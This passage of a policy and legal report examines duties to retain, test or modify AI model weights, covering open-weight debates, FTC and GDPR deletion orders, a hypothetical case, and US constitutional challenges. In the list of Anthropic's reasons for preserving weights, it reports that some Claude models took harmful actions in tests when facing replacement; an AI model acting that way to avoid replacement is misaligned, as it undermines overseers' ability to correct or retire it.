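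The two sides disagree most about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's supporters argue that more people can find and fix flaws in an open model. In a reply published by Anthropic, Amodei argues that wide access may help attackers more in biology, because an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a vaccine or treatment takes years. Amodei wanted testing before release to settle such questions. In Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Nvidia replied that both open and closed models can be misused. That is true, but the company behind a closed model can cut off an abusive customer.

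The most common of the more specific objections to a duty to alter models is that useful knowledge would be lost. One sample question in the test that O'Brien and colleagues used is about which viruses are good at carrying genes into cells, which matters to anyone developing gene therapy. They also left virology and medical genomics out of their check on harmless biology because those subjects overlapped too much with the material they wanted to remove. Their finding of no general harm therefore does not cover the scientists most likely to notice a loss. Those scientists could, however, give the filtered model the papers they need, since it can still use what it reads, or use a hosted model whose provider checks users' identities.

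Tamper resistance could hurt ordinary business customers, who choose open models partly because they can adapt them. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its own model on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Some defences are designed to make a model stop working properly when somebody fine-tunes it for harm, and a developer would have to show that harmless changes do not have the same effect.

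Researchers have a similar worry, because they need open weights to study how models work and fail. They can still study a filtered model, and O'Brien and colleagues published theirs for that purpose. Studying how a model stores dangerous knowledge would require an unfiltered copy, which a developer could share with vetted researchers.

The hardest objection to answer is that an American law would not cover foreign models. Uren, citing a congressional report, writes that in August 2026 about 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute found that open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months on cybersecurity. If American models were filtered, an attacker could download a Chinese one. The objection is strongest when the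 foreign model is as capable as the American one, and weaker when the American model would be the most dangerous one available.

So far, the US government has preferred to promote American models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to encourage their use and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The administration has considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models but has not restricted the models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving leading developers antitrust protection when they cooperate on security. In return, they would regularly publish the weights of capable models that had passed independent risk evaluations. Developers who did not want the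 protection would have no new duties.

A government can also regulate the businesses that host or use foreign models. That would cover companies such as Airbnb, which runs Chinese models through American providers, but not someone with a private copy. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work at certain chokepoints after developers have lost control of the weights. Foreign developers also respond to their own governments, as Tencent and Moonshot did after China proposed its export controls. An agreement between the two governments on what to test for would answer the objection better than a rule from either country alone.

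## Court and regulator orders to delete models

Courts and regulators can order a company to destroy a model, usually because the company trained it on data it had no right to use. If the company also has a legal duty to keep the model's weights and checkpoints, it could be unable to obey both the order and the duty.

### Models built on wrongly obtained data

Lawyers call an order to delete models algorithmic disgorgement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, first used this remedy in 2019 against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

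Everalbum, the target of a 2021 order, ran a photo app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company switched on face recognition for most users, who could not turn it off, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts despite promising to delete them. The next year the agency settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-management app for children as young as eight. According to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), a law firm's newsletter, Kurbo had allegedly collected children's data without properly telling their parents or getting their consent. The third case concerned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition on customers in a way the agency considered unfair.

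| | Everalbum | WW/Kurbo | Rite Aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to delete | Photos and videos from closed accounts; numerical descriptions of faces made without consent | Children's data collected without parental consent | Photos and videos used for facial recognition |
| Models to delete | Any developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric data | Any developed "in whole or in part" with the children's data | Any derived "in whole or in part" from the photos and videos |
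| Deadline for models | 90 days | 90 days | 45 days |
| Proof | Sworn statement | Sworn statement | Sworn statement, and written confirmation requested from third parties |
| Other sanctions | Consent rules for future face recognition | $1.5 million penalty | Five-year ban on facial recognition in its stores |

Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum deletion an "important course correction", the JOLT Digest reports. Google had paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion in earlier privacy cases, but both kept the algorithms they had built with the data. The FTC often cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so deleting the model may be the only way to remove the benefit.

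The phrase "in whole or in part" makes these orders broad. Read literally, they would require a company to delete a model trained on a billion photos if even one came from Ever. That may be tolerable for a face recognition model that the company can rebuild cheaply, but it would be a drastic penalty for a model that cost $100 million to train. The orders would also cover any checkpoint saved after training on the data began, but not earlier ones.

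Proof that a company has deleted its models is weak. An executive swears under penalty of perjury that the files are gone, but deleted files cannot be inspected to confirm this. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum also lets the agency demand further reports and records within ten days, but these would not reveal a hidden copy. The FTC's *Decision and Order* in the Rite Aid case gave the company 60 days to identify everyone outside government who had received the photos or the models, tell them to delete what they had and ask for written confirmation.

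It is also hard to know how much these orders destroyed. JD Supra noted that nothing indicated which algorithms, if any, the Kurbo settlement affected.

The FTC has since become more cautious about burdening AI companies. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, whose tool wrote customer reviews, partly because the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its March 2026 settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photos to the AI company Clarifai, included no fine. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, but the company certified in April that it had deleted the photos, and told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had deleted the models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*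 notes that no outsider knows whether derived models survive elsewhere.

### What European regulators can order

In Europe, national data protection authorities can order deletion under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The European Data Protection Board, to which they belong, issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2024) lists the measures an authority can take when a developer has trained a model unlawfully on personal data. They range from a fine or a temporary limit on processing, to erasing part of the dataset, to erasing the whole dataset, the model, or both. The measure must be proportionate, and the authority can consider whether the developer could retrain the model instead.

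An order to delete a developer's current model could be easier to justify if the developer still has a checkpoint from before the unlawful data entered training, because it can replace the model fairly cheaply by going back to that checkpoint.

Erasing one person's data from a trained model is much harder than erasing a row from a database, because the weights do not store each person's data separately. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, an academic note on the opinion, describes such deletion as technically complex. The developer may have to retrain the model or delete it.

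If a developer unlawfully trains a model on personal data but anonymises the model before deployment, the GDPR does not apply to the anonymised model, and the earlier illegality should not affect its use. The EDPB (2024) wants authorities to judge anonymity case by case, based on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model. In slides, the EDPB (2025) says "the bar is high". A chatbot trained on much of the public web would probably struggle to meet it.

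Authorities have so far rarely used their power over models. After Clearview AI scraped photos of faces from the web, the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million, and the French and Greek authorities ordered it to delete the biometric data, according to Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement*. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* counts the OpenAI fine as the only one of its kind.

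### Copyright suits and the duty to preserve evidence

American copyright law lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of the items used to reproduce them. In its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its work. The request's success depends partly on whether a model contains copies of the newspaper's articles or has only learned from them. The case was still pending in November 2026, and the court had not granted the request.

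Parties to an American lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and in the same litigation Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to save and set apart all the output logs (records of ChatGPT's answers) that it would normally delete. The order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws required it to erase, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI asked the judge to reconsider, but she refused within days because she considered it too early to weigh the burden against the benefit.

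OpenAI's duty to save new logs lasted about four and a half months. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), approved on 9 October, ended that duty as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to website domains that the news publishers had identified.

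The publishers wanted the logs as evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. In December 2025 Judge Wang again ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million logs with identifying details removed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). The following March she ordered it to produce 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She postponed a decision on whether to penalise OpenAI.

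These orders concerned logs, but the same reasoning could apply to weights, since a plaintiff who claims that an old version of a model reproduced articles might want to test that version. If the court then ruled for the plaintiff and ordered the model destroyed, this would not conflict with the duty to preserve the weights, because the defendant would keep them until the case ended and then delete them.

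### Weights that a company keeps by choice

Anthropic decided to preserve weights without any legal duty to do so. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises that the company will keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model with significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gives four reasons:

- In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.
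- Some users value a particular model even after a better one appears.
- Researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

Storing weights is much cheaper than serving a model to the public, and Anthropic calls its promise to preserve them a "small and low-cost first step". It still retires models because the cost of offering them grows roughly in line with their number. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but, as an exception, still offers it to paid users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

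Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights does not cover intermediate checkpoints or training state, and outsiders cannot check whether the company is keeping it. In a document setting out the values it wants Claude to have, Anthropic also makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights.

### One model under two duties

Suppose a safety law requires developers to keep their released weights, and the training state from the end of each main training stage, until five years after they withdraw a model. A company launches a hosted model called Plover in June 2027. The third of its five training stages used recordings of children's voices that the company had collected without parental consent. On 1 March 2029 the company withdraws Plover, and the FTC issues an order on the same terms as Everalbum's.

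The order covers the released weights and the training states from the ends of stages three, four and five. It doesn't cover the files from the first two stages, so the company can resume training from the end of stage two without the recordings. If the company had mixed the recordings into its pretraining data from the start, it would have to delete almost every checkpoint.

Everalbum's terms could reconcile deletion with the safety law, because they let the company keep anything that another law, a court order or the rules on evidence require it to keep. By 30 May 2029, the company must swear to what it has deleted, list what it has kept and name the law that requires it to do so. The safety law stops applying on 1 March 2034, and the company has until 31 March to delete the rest and swear that it has done so. The parents would therefore wait five years for full deletion, while the company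 held a model it was never entitled to build. The terms do not specify where the company must store the files or who may open them.

The exception requires a legal obligation to keep the files, so a promise alone may not qualify. In California, however, SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a company that promised in its framework to keep checkpoints could argue that the law requires it to keep them.

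An order from a European authority would be harder to reconcile with an American safety law. The GDPR exempts data from erasure if a company must keep it under EU or member state law, or needs it for legal claims. An American law requiring retention would not qualify as EU or member state law. OpenAI could meet European privacy concerns by sorting its logs by country and leaving some out, but a developer cannot sort weights that way, because training data from every country affects the same weights.

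### What each way out gives up

A sealed copy would be the simplest arrangement. The company would encrypt the affected files, move them to storage with no network connection and stop using them, much as OpenAI kept its logs in separate tables. Maatman and colleagues conclude that "segregation beats destruction" when evidence may be lost. Investigators could still test Plover and rerun its training. But the parents would have to trust a company that had already misused their children's recordings. The company would be especially tempted to use the training states, since it could resume training from one and present the result as a new model.

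An outside custodian, such as a national laboratory or a firm appointed by a court, could hold the only copy instead. That would remove the temptation for the developer, but it would give the files to another organisation that thieves could attack. The custodian would need security fit for a frontier model and the developer's software to run the model. If the model can reproduce personal data, the transfer would also disclose that data to the custodian. Encryption reduces these problems if the custodian stores the encrypted file and the safety regulator holds the key. A thief would then need both, and the regulator could end the arrangement by destroying the key.

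The company could also delete all the affected files and keep only their fingerprints and the test records. This would protect the parents best, and the fingerprint would still identify an exact copy of the deleted model if one turned up later. But nobody could repeat the tests or look for a danger that the original testers had missed. Even with an exactly repeatable training run, the company could not rebuild Plover, because it would have deleted the recordings too.

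Finally, the legislature could write an exception that specifies whether the duty to delete or the duty to retain takes priority. If deletion always took priority, companies could abuse the rule. The FTC's orders against Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid were settlements, and a company that feared a safety investigation might agree to delete the model that would be investigated. Always putting retention first would routinely delay the deletion of frontier models by five years, making it a weaker penalty.

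A better exception would require the agency seeking deletion to notify the safety regulator, which would then have 60 days to test the model or ask a court to preserve it. If the regulator did neither, the company would delete the model by the usual deadline. A 90-day limit like Everalbum's would leave enough time for this. In Plover's case, the company could immediately delete the three affected training states, which are the files most useful for building on the recordings, and put only the released weights into custody for the 60 days. Investigators could no longer rerun the last three stages, but they could still test the model the public had used.

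These arrangements work only if the company controls the copies. If it had published Plover's weights, notices like Rite Aid's would reach only the business customers it knew about.

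## Constitutional and administrative law objections in the United States

An American company can go to court to challenge a rule that requires it to keep, test or change a model. It can argue that the rule restricts speech, that the agency lacks the power to impose it, that officials are taking property or searching files unlawfully, or that one state is regulating the whole country. No court has yet settled how these arguments apply to model weights. The nearest rulings concern encryption software, files for 3D-printing guns and other AI laws, so much of what lawyers write about weights is prediction.

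### Code as speech

The free speech argument is that software is expression and weights are software, so the First Amendment limits the government's power to stop their publication. Proponents usually cite a group of cases that began in the 1990s, when exporting strong encryption software required a licence. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him share either the source code or the academic paper describing it, according to an article in Lawfare, a legal publication.

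Each federal appeals court covers a region, called a circuit, and its rulings bind only the courts there. Four have considered whether code is speech. The Third Circuit reviewed the three older cases in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (February 2026).

| Case | Code | Ruling | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein (Ninth Circuit, 1999) | Encryption source code | Speech, because cryptographers used it to exchange and test ideas | Withdrawn before a rehearing that never took place |
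| Junger (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | Encryption source code | Protected, but the government may restrict it for what it does if the rule passes a middling test | Binding in its circuit |
| Corley (Second Circuit, 2001) | Source and object code for unlocking DVDs | Speech between programmers, but the ban was valid because it targeted the code's function | Binding in its circuit |
| Defense Distributed (Third Circuit, 2026) | Files for 3D-printing guns | Speech only if the particular use expresses ideas, which the company had not shown | Binding in its circuit |

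In Junger v. Daley, the Sixth Circuit held that the encryption rules had to meet intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must substantially serve an important public interest. It sent the case back without deciding whether the rules passed. None of the encryption cases left a binding ruling that the government could not require a licence.

In a 2026 case, the Third Circuit held that purely functional code, with no expressive purpose or use, falls outside the First Amendment. The case concerned a New Jersey law that made it a crime to give gun-printing files to residents who lack a manufacturer's licence. To decide whether code is protected, judges must consider its type, use and purpose, what it communicates, and who is communicating with whom. The court refused a rehearing in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In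 August, Defense Distributed (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree.

Most weights would probably fail the Third Circuit's test. A weights file is a list of numbers that a computer uses to run a model, and nobody reads it to learn what its author thinks. But O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered biology models so that other researchers could study them, and they could argue that sharing those weights is part of a scientific exchange. A company selling access to a chatbot would find that harder to show. Courts could therefore protect one weights file but not another of the same kind.

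Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a paper on compulsory approval of advanced models, treats three parts of an AI system differently:

- **Algorithms.** Engineers write, read and discuss the code that trains and runs a model, so the First Amendment probably protects it.
- **Weights.** They instruct a machine and nobody discusses them number by number, so they resemble object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and probably get little protection.
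- **Outputs.** A model's answers probably have protection, because a person uses the model to speak and others have a right to listen. The model itself is not a speaker.

In Bernstein, the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on whether the First Amendment protects object code, because it had no evidence of how people used object code to communicate. The paper's argument on weights relies partly on a misreading of the decision as denying that protection. MIRI, which published the paper, calls it a starting point on a subject outside its expertise.

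Other scholars disagree about whether model outputs are protected speech. Salib, a law professor, argues that they are not, but that people who use AI to speak or learn still have a lower level of protection against rules that burden those activities. Another article in Lawfare argues that language models are themselves "pure speech", so restrictions on them must pass the strictest test. It concedes that the point is contestable.

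### Approval before release

Courts almost always reject prior restraints, which are official orders that forbid publication in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing classified documents about the Vietnam War. In 1979, however, a district court stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. A case over open weights could end the same way, since an order against the developer becomes pointless once somebody else has posted a copy.

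If weights are speech, a rule requiring official approval before a model's release looks like a prior restraint. But courts accept licensing systems for speech when they include safeguards. Mark lists four: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Systems that ignore the content of speech, such as park permits, face looser requirements.

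Gottheimer's bill does well on promptness because the NSA's review has a deadline. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the government but would largely prevent court review of an emergency order until the order became final. The administration's unpublished review framework would be the most vulnerable to challenge if it became compulsory, since developers cannot meet a standard they are not allowed to read. The June letter to Anthropic would also have failed as a licensing decision about speech because it did not explain the security problem.

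The safeguards may not be enough if the test depends on a model's output. Checking whether a model gives instructions for growing a virus means reading its answers, so a court could treat the rule as a restriction on content. The government would then have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. Mark thinks it could, citing a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching law and negotiation to designated terrorist groups without requiring the government to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark expects that precedent to support rules aimed at biological weapons better than rules aimed at loss of control, which judges may find too speculative.

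*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, an article in Lawfare, argues that the strict test should not apply to limits on transferring weights, because such limits target what the weights do and the weights generally express nothing. This argument follows Corley closely. But all these arguments rely on cases that did not involve AI models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, sensibly concludes that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Such protections would also answer much of the criticism of the 2026 reviews.

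### Being made to change a model

Of the three duties, a duty to modify is the most vulnerable to a free speech challenge. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) relies on Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 Supreme Court case about how social media companies arrange their feeds, to argue that AI companies make the same kind of editorial choice when they select training data, set a model's goals and design its guardrails. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) cites a 2023 case in which the Court held that a state could not compel a web designer to make wedding sites for same-sex couples. Anthropic writes down the values it wants Claude to have and trains the model on them, so by this argument an order to train in different values compels speech. Özden does not endorse the 2023 decision but notes that it is the law.

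Neither case involved a model, and the argument is much stronger against telling a company what its chatbot should treat as fair, which interferes with the company's opinions, than against making it remove virology papers from the training data. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, made the stronger version of the argument when it sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI decisions that unlawfully disadvantage protected groups. It argued that compliance would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model" to fit the state's views, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

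A law being challenged in Minnesota is closer to a safety rule. It bans AI tools that turn real photos of people into sexual images, with penalties of up to $500,000, and took effect on 1 August. A company can comply by changing its model or adding a filter. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that xAI sued on 27 July, calling the law a content-based ban on speech, and that the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company. On 4 September a district judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* adds that the judge also found that the public interest favoured the state. On 2 October an appeals court temporarily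 blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Neither order settles whether a state can make a company remove an ability from its image generator.

A duty to test is less open to challenge, unless failing the test blocks the release. Companies can still object to publishing the results, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. The best evidence on that objection is a March 2026 ruling on AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The district court found that the law probably compels only commercial speech, which gives customers information about a product, and is likely valid, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and in July the state urged that court to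 uphold the ruling, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

The same reasoning could support the reporting rules in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, though a catastrophic risk assessment resembles a product label less than a list of datasets does. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) treats the California case as an early test for such laws.

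A duty to retain checkpoints is the safest of the three. It neither stops a company from publishing anything nor makes it say anything.

### Agencies without a statute

In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of great economic or political importance. The Court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's claim that the Clean Air Act let it push power companies from coal towards other energy sources. Two years later, in Loper Bright, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

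Compulsory approval of frontier models would almost certainly count as a major question, and Mark finds no existing law that clearly authorises it. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, can set voluntary standards but cannot enforce them. President Biden's 2023 order used the information-gathering power in the Defense Production Act, which helps the government secure supplies for national defence. President Trump later revoked the order. Nobody challenged it in court, so its legality remains untested.

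Without a new statute, an agency would therefore have the weakest legal basis for ordering companies to modify their models, and an almost equally weak one for making release depend on a test. The Defense Production Act gives better support for demanding information about training runs. Requiring companies to keep checkpoints is closer to demanding information than to either of the other two requirements, though the Act does not mention it. The objection that the agency lacks authority would largely disappear if Congress passed one of the pending bills, and the doctrine behind it does not apply to state agencies acting under state law.

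Even with a statute, an agency must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires it to explain its rules, apply them consistently, and usually consult the public. According to Mark, White House review of a draft can take up to 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60 days, and a second White House review can take another 90. Together, these steps can take seven to eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule. Anthropic moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 in about three months. Congress could shorten the process by setting a deadline or exempting the rules from White House review.

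### How far export controls reach

Export controls are the main exception, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over emerging technology. The June order cited that act. The department's rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order could cover Anthropic's foreign employees. The rules do not restrict a release to Americans, so a company that checked nationality at login could have kept its domestic customers.

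The export rules mostly do not cover published weights, because they do not apply to software that is already available to the public without restriction. A January 2025 rule that would have controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations also exempted published ones, and the Commerce Department announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. Officials might still write to a developer before publication to say that posting the weights online counts as an export. The developer would then be in nearly the same position as Bernstein, and would have a stronger free speech argument than Anthropic had over a hosted model.

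The 2018 Act exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on court review, so a company would have to argue that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it. In a separate dispute, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August on the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and on Trump's ban on federal use of its products. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it proper notice and acted arbitrarily, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. A company fighting an export order could normally make only the retaliation and notice arguments.

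The ruling means that officials cannot use a valid power over a company to punish criticism. A licensing system would give them many more opportunities to do so, which is another reason for written standards. The ruling does not oblige the government to buy from Anthropic, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* notes, and it did not decide whether the June export ban was lawful.

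### Handing over weights

A company could object that a demand for its weights, code and training data under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is a taking of its property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay.

The leading case is Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency safety data to register its pesticides, and it objected that the agency could use the data for competitors' applications and disclose some of it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. Using or disclosing data that Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978 could be a taking, because the law at that time promised to keep trade secrets confidential. Using or disclosing data submitted after Congress changed the terms was not a taking, because Monsanto knew the new terms and submitted the data in exchange for permission to sell.

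Because the bill does not promise secrecy, a company that handed over its weights would have a weaker claim if they leaked than it would under a bill that protected them properly.

A company could cite Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015) in response. In that case, the government required raisin growers to give up part of their crop as a condition of selling the rest. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking because selling raisins is not a special government benefit. It distinguished Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, a pesticide case, because raisins are "a healthy snack." A model that can help someone attack a power grid is more like a pesticide, but many other models trained with more than 10^26 operations may not be.

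The usual remedy for a taking is money, so a takings claim would rarely stop a test. The loss would be small if officials used a sealed copy and then deleted it, since the developer would still have its model and its competitors would not. Publishing the weights, however, would destroy most of their value as a trade secret. The AB 2013 litigation cannot settle the takings question, because that law does not require companies to disclose weights, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out.

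The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches raise a separate problem. In Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court considered a city law that let police demand to see hotels' guest registers on the spot. It held that hotels must have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before they face a penalty. Officials can inspect "closely regulated" industries without a warrant, but the Court said it had recognised only four: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. AI development is unlikely to join them soon.

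Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a company that refused a request it considered too broad could face a fine of at least $1 million a day. If a judge took 30 days to rule on the objection, the fine could total at least $30 million. The bill could avoid this by suspending the fine until the judge ruled.

The hotels in *Patel* challenged only the inspection of their registers, not the duty to keep them. A duty to retain checkpoints is similarly secure, but official inspection of those checkpoints could be challenged. Of the duties to retain, test and modify, the duty to test is the most vulnerable to challenge if it requires a company to hand over its files, and much less so if the testers work on the company's own servers. A duty to modify a model could lower its value, but courts seldom treat a safety rule for a dangerous product as a taking.

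### One state and a national market

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred that a state may not unduly burden that trade even where Congress has not acted. xAI also used this argument against Colorado, saying the state's law would apply to any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the company had built or used it.

In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the claim that a state law is invalid merely because it has large effects in other states. The case concerned a California ban on the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. A company can still ask a court to weigh a law's burden on national trade against its local benefits, a test called Pike balancing, but these challenges rarely succeed.

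A duty to modify weights is the most likely to fail that test. A developer can add a filter for customers in one state, but it cannot cheaply train a separate model for them. If a state with 2% of a company's customers required it to filter its pretraining data, the company would have to retrain a $100 million model for everybody or leave the state. The benefit is also hard to count, because preventing a pandemic helps the whole country and only a small part of that benefit is local. If a second state banned companies from removing scientific knowledge, no single set of weights could satisfy both states.

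Testing and retention requirements cause far less conflict, because a company can show the same test results to several states and one archive of checkpoints would satisfy them all.

The federal government has also begun challenging state AI laws. After a December 2025 executive order, a Justice Department memo in January set up a task force solely to challenge these laws, on grounds that include interstate commerce. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the task force cannot displace a state law by itself, because only Congress or a court can do that. In Colorado, the department joined xAI's case and added its own argument that the state's law compelled discrimination and so denied people equal protection.

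The court in that case did not rule on whether the law was constitutional. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered the company's request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. By July the state had repealed the law, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. A company can therefore defeat a state law without winning on any of these arguments, if the legislature repeals or changes it because of the cost and uncertainty of the lawsuit.
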